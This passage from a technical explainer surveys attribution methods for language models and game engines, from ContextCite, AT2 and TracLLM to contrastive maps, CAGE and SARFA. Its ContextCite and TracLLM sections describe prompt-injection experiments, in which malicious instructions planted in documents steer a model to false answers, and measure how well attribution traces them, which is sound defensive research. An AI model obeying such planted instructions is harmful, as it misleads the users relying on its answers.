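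With more copies, the Shapley value and the linear fit no longer match. If ten sentences state the same fact, each has a Shapley value of 0.08. A linear fit that weights all subsets equally gives each one only about 0.0016, because a sentence matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens in 1 of every 512 subsets. Kernel SHAP, a method from 2017, weights the subsets so that the linear fit produces Shapley values. Redundancy is also common outside text. In the board game Othello, for example, several lines of discs can each make the same move legal.

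### What to remove, and what replaces it

In the redundancy example, suppose A and B are in the same document. If the unit of ablation is a document instead of a sentence, leave-one-out gives that document 0.8. The choice of unit therefore affects the scores as well as the map's level of detail. Larger units also take fewer passes, but they can't show which sentence in a document mattered. Single words are difficult to ablate because they depend heavily on each other. Deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and deleting a verb can make the meaning unclear.

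Even whole sentences can depend on each other for their meaning. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. The ablation removes one fact and changes another, and the score combines both effects.

Software can replace text with one of the baselines described earlier, such as a mask token or zero vectors, instead of deleting it. It can also leave the text in place and block the model's attention to it in every layer. Each option can create inputs unlike those in the model's training data.

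### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, fits a linear surrogate model to a small number of random ablations. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Create random versions of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of 1/2.
3. For each version, run the model and record the probability p of the original response.
4. Convert each probability to ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, so that the fit can't predict an impossible probability.
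5. Fit a linear model to these values with LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero.
6. Use the weight of each sentence as its score.

In ContextCite's main example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and the method used only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't find 98 weights from 32 measurements, because infinitely many solutions fit equally well. LASSO can work because it looks for a solution in which most weights are zero, and most responses do seem to depend on only a few sentences. Under suitable conditions, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the response. The values from step 4 fell into four clusters, one for each combination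 of keeping or removing those two sentences, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one.

ContextCite can also score a single sentence of the response by measuring the probability of that sentence given the context and the earlier part of the response. The same 32 passes work for every sentence. However, this method can miss the context's indirect influence. Suppose a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context may get no credit for the second sentence, even if the birth year came from the context, because the model can work out the age from the first sentence.

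Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks, two for question answering and one for news summarization. They measured how much the response's log-probability fell after they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also made new random ablations, added up the scores of the remaining sentences, and checked whether higher sums went with higher probabilities. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, averaged attention weights, gradient norms and a measure of similarity in meaning. More ablations improved it further. No method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is deleted, but leave-one-out needs an average of 166 passes on the benchmark with the longest contexts.

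Both measures define importance as the effect of deletion, which ContextCite learns to predict, so they favour it over gradients. They are the right test for a user who wants to know what deletion would do. Scores for single words predicted the effects of new ablations less well than scores for sentences did, perhaps because a response depends on more words than sentences or because words interact more.

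The scores can be used to find prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a document that the model reads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that the injection ranked first more than 95% of the time. Their table lists 98.8% for Llama-3-8B but only 90% and 85% for two kinds of attack on Phi-3-mini, whose test sets had only about 20 examples each. In one case where the injection did not rank first, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and the top-scoring sentence was about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the injection, so the map was probably right about the cause.

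A sentence can support the response and still get a low score. If the model can produce a fact from its training alone, deleting the sentence that states it may have no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect the linear fit to break down when many sentences repeat the same information. In the example with ten copies, 32 random ablations would have about a 3% chance of including at least one that removes all ten. A user can check the fit by setting aside a few ablations and testing how well the scores predict their results.

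### Do attention weights explain predictions?

Ablation takes a lot of compute because every new response needs new passes through the model, whereas the model computes attention weights anyway. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether those weights explain anything.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarises two 2019 studies that counted against using attention weights to measure importance. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, and that they could often change the weights without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that attention weights predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but less well than gradients do. Bastings and Filippova's objection that attention to a position isn't necessarily attention to the word at that position also applies.

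However, a transformer can move information between positions only through attention, so the weights must have something to do with a token's influence. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as an explanation in their 2019 paper *Attention is not not Explanation*. The weights' poor correlation with gradients is weak evidence against them, since gradients also do badly in many tests. The finding that different weights can give the same output is more serious, but it is also compatible with the weights being informative. If a prompt contains two redundant sentences, a model could attend to either one alone and give the same answer, and its weights would still show which one it had used.

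Tests of averaged weights have given mixed results. The weights beat every gradient method in the comparison by Jantsch and colleagues. In the ContextCite experiments, they came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

The 2025 method, AT2, starts from the observation that attention heads do different jobs. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head attended strongly to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the article, while others attended to apparently unrelated words. An average treats all these heads alike. AT2 instead gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a source as

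score = θ₁ · attention₁ + θ₂ · attention₂ + …

where attentionₕ is the total weight that head h puts on the source, averaged over the tokens of the response.

For example, suppose a model has two heads:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | AT2 with θ₁ = 0.1, θ₂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Sentence B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The average ranks B first, but if ablations have shown that head 2 is the better guide, AT2 ranks A first.

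Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ablations to fit the coefficients. For each of 2,000 training examples, they blocked attention to random sets of tokens 32 times. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the resulting probabilities. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. ContextCite at 32 passes per response would use as many after about 2,000 responses. Once the coefficients are fitted, AT2 produces a new map in less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

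AT2 did about as well as surrogate models that used many ablations for every response, and better than gradient norms and averaged attention. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention failed. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 successfully on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, to trace its final answers back to sentences in that reasoning.

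These results show that attention weights contain enough information to predict how removing text will affect the output, and that averaging the weights is unreliable at least partly because it treats every head alike. They don't show that raw weights are explanations, because AT2 needs thousands of ablations to learn which heads to rely on. They also don't show that the heads with large coefficients cause the output, since a head could track the important text without contributing to the answer.

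### Finding a few passages in a long document

Even leave-one-out can take minutes when the context is longer than 10,000 words. Wang and colleagues' method, TracLLM, reduces the computation by searching for the K most influential passages instead of scoring every passage separately.

Suppose there are 200 passages and K is 5. TracLLM first divides them into eight groups of 25, scores each group as if it were a single passage, and keeps the best five. It splits each of those in half, scores the ten new groups, and again keeps five. After six rounds the groups are single passages, and TracLLM has never compared more than ten groups at once. But an important passage could be discarded early if its group gets a low score.

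Wang and colleagues prove that this can't happen in two idealised cases, provided that the method uses exact Shapley values and K is large enough. In the first, the model gives the answer exactly when the prompt contains every passage in a certain set. In the second, any one passage from the set is enough. In both cases, groups containing at least one of these passages have positive Shapley values, and all other groups have a value of 0. Real prompts may fit neither case, and TracLLM only estimates Shapley values.

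A Shapley value averages the rise in probability over all orders, but TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the rises. In the redundancy example, A and B would each score 0.8 instead of 0.4. This makes influential passages easier to find, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect. TracLLM also runs the search with leave-one-out and single-text scores, and keeps each passage's highest score.

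In the main test, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction into a document five times and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the false answer. Precision is the share of those five that contained any of the inserted text. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MuSiQue, a set of questions with documents of about 11,000 words.

| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
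|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 455.9 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 410.7 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 |

We should expect leave-one-out to score low with five copies, since deleting any one of them changes very little. The method correctly measures the effect of that deletion, but not whether the copy could produce the output by itself. More surprisingly, testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. Testing passages alone is the simplest method, and it is enough when every copy of an instruction works by itself.

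TracLLM has a clearer advantage in other conditions. When the document contained the instruction only once, TracLLM found an average of 93% of the malicious passages across three sets of documents, compared with 84% for the single-text method. In a test on GPT-4o-mini, the attack needed two texts, one giving Bob's favourite phrase and the other containing an instruction to output it. TracLLM found 95% of these texts, compared with 14% for the single-text method.

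Shapley values from 20 random orders were about as precise as TracLLM, but on documents of about 18,000 words they took more than 70 minutes per answer, compared with about 11 for TracLLM. Eleven minutes is still too long for live chat, and Wang and colleagues suggest using TracLLM to investigate attacks and errors after they happen. When each MuSiQue document contained three copies of the instruction, removing the five passages TracLLM ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%.

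### Models behind an interface

Many commercial models return only text, so a user can't measure the probability of the original answer. The user can instead generate a new answer after each ablation and compare it with the original. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-4o-mini using BLEU, a score based on shared words and phrases. This method needs many paid queries for each prompt, and a harmless change of wording can look like an effect of the ablation.

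In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate tool for each model. They first collect prompts and responses from the target model. A small network learns to measure how well a prompt and a response fit together by telling real pairs from mismatched ones. They then train a second network to select prompt sentences that fit a chosen sentence of the response, so that the remaining sentences fit it poorly. The finished tool, ESCI, has 181 million parameters and explains new prompts without querying the target model.

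Training ESCI took 20,000 queries. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with LIME, an older method that also fits a linear model to ablations, at 1,000 queries per prompt. At that rate, ESCI saves queries after 20 prompts. But ContextCite found useful scores with 32 ablations. If 32 queries per prompt were enough here, ESCI would save queries only after 625 prompts, although comparisons of generated text are noisier than probabilities and may well need more.

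To test the maps, Rezaee and colleagues gave the target model a list of facts about a person and asked it to write a biography. They then ran the model with only the selected facts, and again with only the others. A good selection should preserve the target sentence in the first run and lose it in the second, so a larger gap between the runs is better. They measured the gap in several ways, including whether the new text implied the target sentence and how probable that sentence remained.

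| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: implied | Gemma-2-9B: implied | Llama-3.1-8B: probability | Gemma-2-9B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME without probabilities | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Target model rates its own prompt | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |

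ESCI was far better than random selection, but LIME beat it in every column. Simple word matching also beat it when the measure was probability, which is understandable in a task where the response largely restates the facts. Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI does better than the target model's own ratings when the measure is implication. That is true for Llama but not for Gemma.

The saving in queries also changes what the map can show. LIME measures how the model's response changes when parts of this particular prompt are removed. ESCI has learned which prompt sentences usually go with which responses, and Rezaee and colleagues call its output observational, not causal. In one of their examples, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five". For one sentence of the answer, ESCI gave 0.82 to the request for a simple explanation and 0.18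 to the question. Two commercial models that rated the same sentences gave the question 0.70 and 0.80. Either weighting could be right, since the request shapes the style and the question supplies the topic. Deleting each sentence and querying the model again would at least show how the answer changes without it.

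## Which output should the map explain?

Every attribution method scores inputs by their effect on a number the model produces. The gradient methods used the predicted token's logit, and most of the ablation methods used the probability of an answer. A word can have a large effect on one of these numbers and none on the other.

Suppose a model has to continue "Can you stop the dog from", and its vocabulary contains only "barking", "crying" and "walking". Each word of the prompt adds a fixed amount to each logit. Three words have the effects below, and the others have none.

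| | Barking | Crying | Walking | Barking minus crying | Barking minus walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| from | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A map of the logit for "barking" ranks "from" first. But "from" raises all three logits equally, and softmax depends only on the differences between them, so "from" has no effect on any probability.

The logits add up to 6, 4 and 4, which gives "barking" a probability of about 0.79. If we apply gradient × input to the logarithm of that probability, "stop" and "dog" each score 0.21 and "from" scores 0. The general formula is

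score for ln p(target) = Σₖ pₖ · (score for the target's logit − score for token k's logit)

where k runs over the whole vocabulary. A map of the log-probability is therefore an average of comparisons between the target and every other token, weighted by how probable those tokens are. In a real vocabulary, "from" would usually keep some credit, because it makes "barking" more likely than words such as "the". Gradient × input ranks tokens the same way for the probability as for its logarithm. When the model is almost certain of its prediction, both sets of scores tend to shrink towards zero because the alternatives have hardly any weight, but the scores for the logit do not.

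### One word instead of another

The last two columns of the table each compare the target token with a single contrast token. Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced this kind of map for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, using the same prompt with GPT-2. Ordinary gradient × input usually gave the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word rules out verbs without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than another verb with that ending. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the map highlighted "dog". With "walking" as the contrast token, it highlighted "stop".

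The contrastive version of gradient × input replaces the target's logit with a difference:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∇ᵢ(logit of target − logit of contrast)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to that embedding. The ablation score is how much setting xᵢ to zero lowers the same difference. Each score equals the ordinary score for the target token minus that for the contrast token, so swapping the two tokens reverses every sign.

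Subtracting the contrast token's gradient norm from the target's doesn't give the norm of the gradient of their difference. If an input token's gradient is (3, 1) for the target and (3, −1) for the contrast, both L1 norms are 4, so subtracting them gives 0. But the gradient of the difference is (0, 2), which has a norm of 2. This norm also stays the same if the target and contrast are swapped, so it can't show which of them an input word favoured.

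### Do contrastive maps find the right words?

Yin and Neubig tested the maps on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the evidence for "themselves" over "herself" is "teenagers". They wrote rules to find such evidence automatically, then scored each map by where it ranked the evidence (1 for first place, 1/2 for second), as in the earlier test of subjects and verbs. The table shows some of the results for a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Distance is the average number of tokens from the evidence to the prediction.

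| The model must choose | Distance | Gradient × input | Contrastive gradient × input | Ablation | Contrastive ablation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gender of a pronoun | 2.9 | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.964 | 0.718 |
| A verb, after a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.502 | 0.494 |
| A noun, after "this" and an adjective | 2.1 | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.680 | 0.406 |
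| A noun, directly after "this" | 1.0 | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.363 | 0.449 |

Contrastive maps did better than ordinary ones when the evidence was further back, but worse when it was the last word. The ordinary map's score of 0.983 in the bottom row may have little to do with grammar, since that map tends to rank the last word highest anyway. But contrastive ablation scored below random there, so the problem isn't limited to one method.

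The gains were also uneven across models. Yin and Neubig tested three methods on 11 types of sentence with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. Contrast improved the ranking in 41 of the 66 comparisons. It helped ablation on 9 of the 11 sentence types with each model, but it helped gradient × input on only 3 with GPT-Neo.

### Can people predict the model better?

Yin and Neubig also ran a study with 10 graduate students in machine learning. The students saw a prompt and two easily confused words, such as "black" and "green", and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Most questions came with a map. Each student answered 400 questions, and GPT-2 had picked the correct word in half of them, so knowing the right answer didn't help the students guess the model's choice.

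| Map shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Ablation | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Contrastive ablation | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

After allowing for differences between students and between word pairs, contrastive maps improved the accuracy of the students' guesses by 1.5 percentage points, a small effect on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050). The students rated contrastive ablation maps useful much more often than ordinary ones, but their guesses improved far less than their ratings. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when a developer would most want a map, their guesses were close to chance with every kind of map.

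### Choosing the contrast token

A contrastive map explains only why a model favored one output over another, and the user has to choose which outputs to compare. Sometimes the choice is obvious, for example when a model writes "he" where the text calls for "she". Tan and colleagues use contrasts to study failures of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models.

Similar contrast tokens often produce similar maps, which helps when there is no obvious alternative to choose. Yin and Neubig contrasted frequent target words with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, across 500 sentences per target, and grouped the contrast tokens by the similarity of their maps. For the target "he", one group consisted of female pronouns. For "black", colours formed one group, while nationalities and place names formed another. Words such as "relativity" helped GPT-2 choose "black" over other colours, presumably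 because the text was about black holes. A map that contrasts "black" with "red" can therefore stand in for maps that use many other colours, but it may not explain well why the model didn't write "Asian".

### Tracing updates to the difference

ALTI-Logit, which did best on GPT-2 in the comparison by Arras and colleagues, can also explain the difference between two logits. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) calculates each layer's update to the target's logit by multiplying the vector that the layer adds at the final position by the target's column of the unembedding matrix. Subtracting the same product for the contrast token gives the layer's update to the difference.

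The attention part of each update splits exactly into contributions from the vectors at earlier positions. Because those vectors already mix information from several tokens, ALTI-Logit estimates how much of each one came from each token of the prompt:

scoreₛ = Σ over layers and positions j of (update from position j) · (share of token s in the vector at j)

In Ferrando and colleagues' example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it contributes 10/2 + 4/4 = 6. If the same positions add 7 and 6 to the logit of a contrast token, "upon" contributes 7/2 + 6/4 = 5 to that logit, and its contrastive score is 6 − 5 = 1.

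The next table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on the same kind of ranking test. All the methods are contrastive. "Untraced" is a simpler version that credits each update to the token at that position and ignores the mixing.

| The model must choose | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Untraced | Ablation | Gradient norm | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verb far from its subject | 16.4 | 0.625 | 0.418 | 0.411 | 0.489 | 0.226 |
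| A verb, after a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.945 | 0.873 | 0.576 | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| The gender of a pronoun | 3.2 | 0.974 | 0.790 | 0.974 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| A living thing, not an object | 3.3 | 0.514 | 0.368 | 0.506 | 0.721 | 0.369 |
| A noun, after "this" and an adjective | 2.1 | 0.615 | 0.932 | 0.631 | 0.205 | 0.413 |

Tracing was most useful over long distances. When the evidence was two tokens away, the untraced version did much better, perhaps because the vector at "this" still mainly represented that word and the estimated shares only added error.

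The map still leaves out the feed-forward layers' updates to the difference. Ferrando and colleagues found one unit in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small that consistently favoured singular nouns after "this" or "that". The unit's effect depends on the earlier word, but the map attributes none of that effect to the word.

### Scores for a whole answer

An answer usually has many tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs:

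ln p(answer) = ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2, given token 1) + …

Maps of each token's log-probability add up to a map for the whole answer, but maps of drops in probability don't. Suppose removing sentence A lowers the probability of one answer token from 1 to 0.01, and removing sentence B lowers another from 0.01 to 0.0001. Either edit makes the whole answer 100 times less likely, so each sentence scores 4.6 on the log scale. By drop in token probability, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.0099. The log scale is right for explaining the exact text, but it can give a high score to a sentence that affected only an unusual turn of phrase.

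Some methods measure the change in the model's whole set of next-token probabilities instead of the probability of the token it wrote. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) weighted by p, where p and q are the probabilities before and after an edit. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and an edit changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the first token's score is 0 because its probability is unchanged, but the divergence is about 0.42 because the probabilities of the alternatives changed.

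*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also explains the probability of a whole response, but without deleting or masking anything. The method compares that probability with its average over every token that could have stood at one position in the prompt, weighting each token by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. The paper tests it against other methods on only seven prompts and six models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters, so there is little evidence yet that it gives better maps.

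### Influence through earlier steps

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a map of the final answer can miss most of the prompt's influence. Take this problem and response:

- P1: Ann has 3 boxes.
- P2: Each box holds 4 pens.
- P3: She gives away 2 pens.
- G1: There are 3 × 4 = 12 pens.
- G2: That leaves 12 − 2 = 10.
- G3: The answer is 10.

When software ablates P1, the model can still copy "10" from G2. P1 therefore scores close to 0 for G3, even though the calculation started from P1. The same thing happens in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example of a birth year and an age.

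Explaining the whole response, including its reasoning, would give P1 credit through G1. But it would give just as much credit to a prompt sentence that influenced only a digression, even if the answer didn't depend on that digression.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that follows influence through the intermediate steps. It takes any attribution method that can score every earlier sentence or token, and applies it to each part of the response in turn. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total. If the raw scores for G3 are 0.5 for P3, −1 for G1 and 4.5 for G2, the weights become 0.1, 0 and 0.9. The weights for the whole response might be:

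| | P1 | P2 | P3 | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| G2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| G3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

These weights form a graph whose arrows run from earlier sentences to later ones. To find the influence of a prompt sentence on the answer, CAGE multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds the products. P1 and P2 each have one path, through G1 and G2. P3 has a direct path and another through G2.

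| | Direct weight | Influence along all paths |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| P2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| P3 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.46 |

The direct map would suggest that the answer depended only on the pens Ann gave away. If A is the full table of weights, with a row of zeros for each prompt sentence, this formula finds the influence for every sentence at once:

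Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct influence, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. Walker and Ewetz also print a simpler sum for a single row, but read literally it stops at two steps and would give P1 and P2 nothing here.

The prompt's scores for each output sentence add up to 1, so they can't show how much the prompt mattered overall. Two raw scores of 0.001 become weights of 0.5 each, even if the model wrote the sentence almost entirely from what it learned in training. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any sentence that counted against the output. Walker and Ewetz found that propagating raw scores could produce huge values and repeated sign changes. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

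### How well does CAGE work?

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They compared it with direct maps from the same five underlying methods. For arithmetic problems, they inserted irrelevant sentences into the prompt and checked whether the original sentences received similar shares of the credit. A sentence counted as covered if its share was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. In the example about pens, which has three original sentences, that range is 1/6 to 1/2. CAGE's scores would cover all three sentences, and the direct scores would cover none.

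CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 40%. Nearly all of the large gains came from methods that ablate or replace text. The table shows integrated gradients and one of these methods, which replaces sentences with end-of-text tokens and measures the fall in log-probability.

| | Ablation, direct | Ablation, CAGE | Integrated gradients, direct | Integrated gradients, CAGE |
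|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.237 | 0.420 | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.191 | 0.442 | 0.382 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.582 | 0.580 |

Equal shares are a questionable standard because one sentence may matter more than another, so Walker and Ewetz also removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better than the direct map in all 120 comparisons, which covered arithmetic, questions that require several facts, and listing facts from the prompt. The average gains were between 11% and 16%, but some individual gains were tiny. For one method on Qwen3 8B, the error measure fell only from 0.185 to 0.184.

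The listing task shows how easy it is to read too much into a graph. In one example, a response repeated three of five facts, and Walker and Ewetz mapped the last two it listed. CAGE also credited the fact listed first. They conclude that the model was tracking what it had already written to avoid repeating it. That may be true, but the graph would show the same credit if the first item had influenced only the format of the later ones.

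The underlying attribution method can matter more than the graph. On Qwen3 8B, direct integrated gradients covered more of the arithmetic sentences than ablation with CAGE did. Ablation did better in the removal test, where its error with CAGE was 0.154, compared with 0.196 for integrated gradients with CAGE. That test replaces sentences with end-of-text tokens, as the ablation method does, which probably gives ablation an advantage.

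## How can a map show which board squares drive a move?

For a program that plays a board game, the most useful map scores the squares of the board. If the program receives the board as its input, we can make this map by ablation, which means removing a piece and running the program again to see whether it still chooses the same move. A language model that reads only a list of moves has no board in its input. To score squares for such a model, we first have to find out whether it has an internal record of the board, and then alter that record.

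### Programs that receive the board

Many game programs estimate the reward that will follow from each legal move, called the move's value, and choose the move with the highest value. In 2018, Iyer and colleagues scored each piece by how far the chosen move's value falls when that piece is removed. But some pieces matter to every move. Removing a queen, for example, usually makes the whole position worse, so the queen gets a high score even if it has nothing to do with the chosen move.

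*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a position in which Stockfish, a strong chess program, moves a white bishop to b6. A white knight protects the bishop, which traps Black's rook and queen. The older maps highlight White's queen even though it plays no part in the trap.

Their method, SARFA, has two parts. The first asks whether the removal hurts the chosen move more than the others. It turns the values Q into shares with a softmax:

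P(chosen) = e^Q(chosen) / Σₐ e^Q(a)

where a runs over all the moves that are legal both before and after the removal. The fall in this share is

Δp = P(chosen) before − P(chosen) after

The second part asks whether the removal rearranges the other moves. SARFA leaves out the chosen move, applies softmax to the rest, and measures how much the result changes with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D from the previous section. It converts D to a number between 0 and 1 and combines the two parts with a harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

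K = 1 / (1 + D)

score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose three moves have values (2, 1, 1), so the program chooses the first. The table shows four pieces whose removal has different effects.

| Values after removal | Fall in chosen move's value | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| (2, 3, 3) | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |

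The first piece is like the queen. Removing it lowers every move's value by 1, so the moves' shares stay the same and SARFA gives the piece a score of 0. The second piece matters only to the chosen move and scores 0.59.

The last two rows are less convincing. Puri and colleagues want a low score for a piece whose removal only improves other moves, such as a black pawn on c6 that blocks a different bishop move. In the third row, K lowers the score only from 0.50 to 0.46. In the fourth, the two alternatives improve equally, so K has no effect and the score is the same as in the second row. This is unavoidable with softmax, because (2, 3, 3) is (0, 1, 1) with 2 added to each value. SARFA therefore gives a contrastive explanation of why the program preferred one move to the others, but it can't show whether a piece made the chosen move good or made the alternatives bad.

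SARFA needs only the values of the moves, so it works even on an engine that has no gradients. Stockfish 10, the version used in these experiments, has none because it searches ahead and evaluates positions with hand-built rules.

### Forty chess players

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people. They gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came either with no map or with a map from one of three methods. The 2018 method of Greydanus and colleagues measures changes in the program's preferences over all moves or in its estimate of the whole position.

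| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but in the table, players who saw those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players who saw none. The introduction also lists SARFA's advantage over existing approaches as nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time, but the table gives neither figure for either rival method. If the table is right, a map that highlights the wrong pieces is much worse than no map.

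The SARFA result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the maps are faithful. A map of Stockfish's move in a puzzle hints at the solution by highlighting the pieces involved. Another test measured plausibility by comparing the maps for 100 puzzles with the pieces that three stronger players had marked as important. SARFA scored 0.92, where random scores would get about 0.5 and perfect agreement would get 1.

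SARFA also has limits because it removes pieces one at a time. It can't score an empty square, even though a chess move often depends on an open line between two pieces. It can't score a king either, because a position without a king is illegal. Like leave-one-out on text, it can miss pieces that do the same job as each other.

### Removing a piece and playing on

One advantage of testing on games rather than text or photographs is that a board with a piece missing is usually still a valid position, and the program can play on from it. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, used this property in Breakthrough, a game in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board. He trained a neural network to play it and used several attribution methods to explain its estimate of who was winning. He then removed the piece each method ranked highest or lowest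 and let the program finish the game against itself.

The table covers positions that the network rated as even. With nothing removed, the player to move won 51% of these games.

| Method | Wins without the top-ranked piece | Wins without the bottom-ranked piece |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 49% | 52% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 43% |
| Removing one piece at a time | 31% | 46% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% |
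| Shapley values from random orders | 38% | 58% |

Removing the piece that the gradient ranked highest made almost no difference. This makes sense because a gradient measures the effect of having slightly less of a piece, while in a board game a piece is either on the board or off it. The two methods that altered many pieces at once, LIME and Shapley values, were the best at finding a piece the player could do without. Removing that piece even helped the player, perhaps because a player in Breakthrough can lose by being forced to make a bad move.

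Removing one piece at a time identified the most damaging loss in these positions. But in a separate test, it was the worst method for identifying the piece that won the game a few moves later. This may be because another piece could often have won instead, so removing the eventual winner would have had little effect.

### A model that reads only moves

Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps a straight line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The line can run in any of eight directions, and all trapped discs flip to the player's colour.

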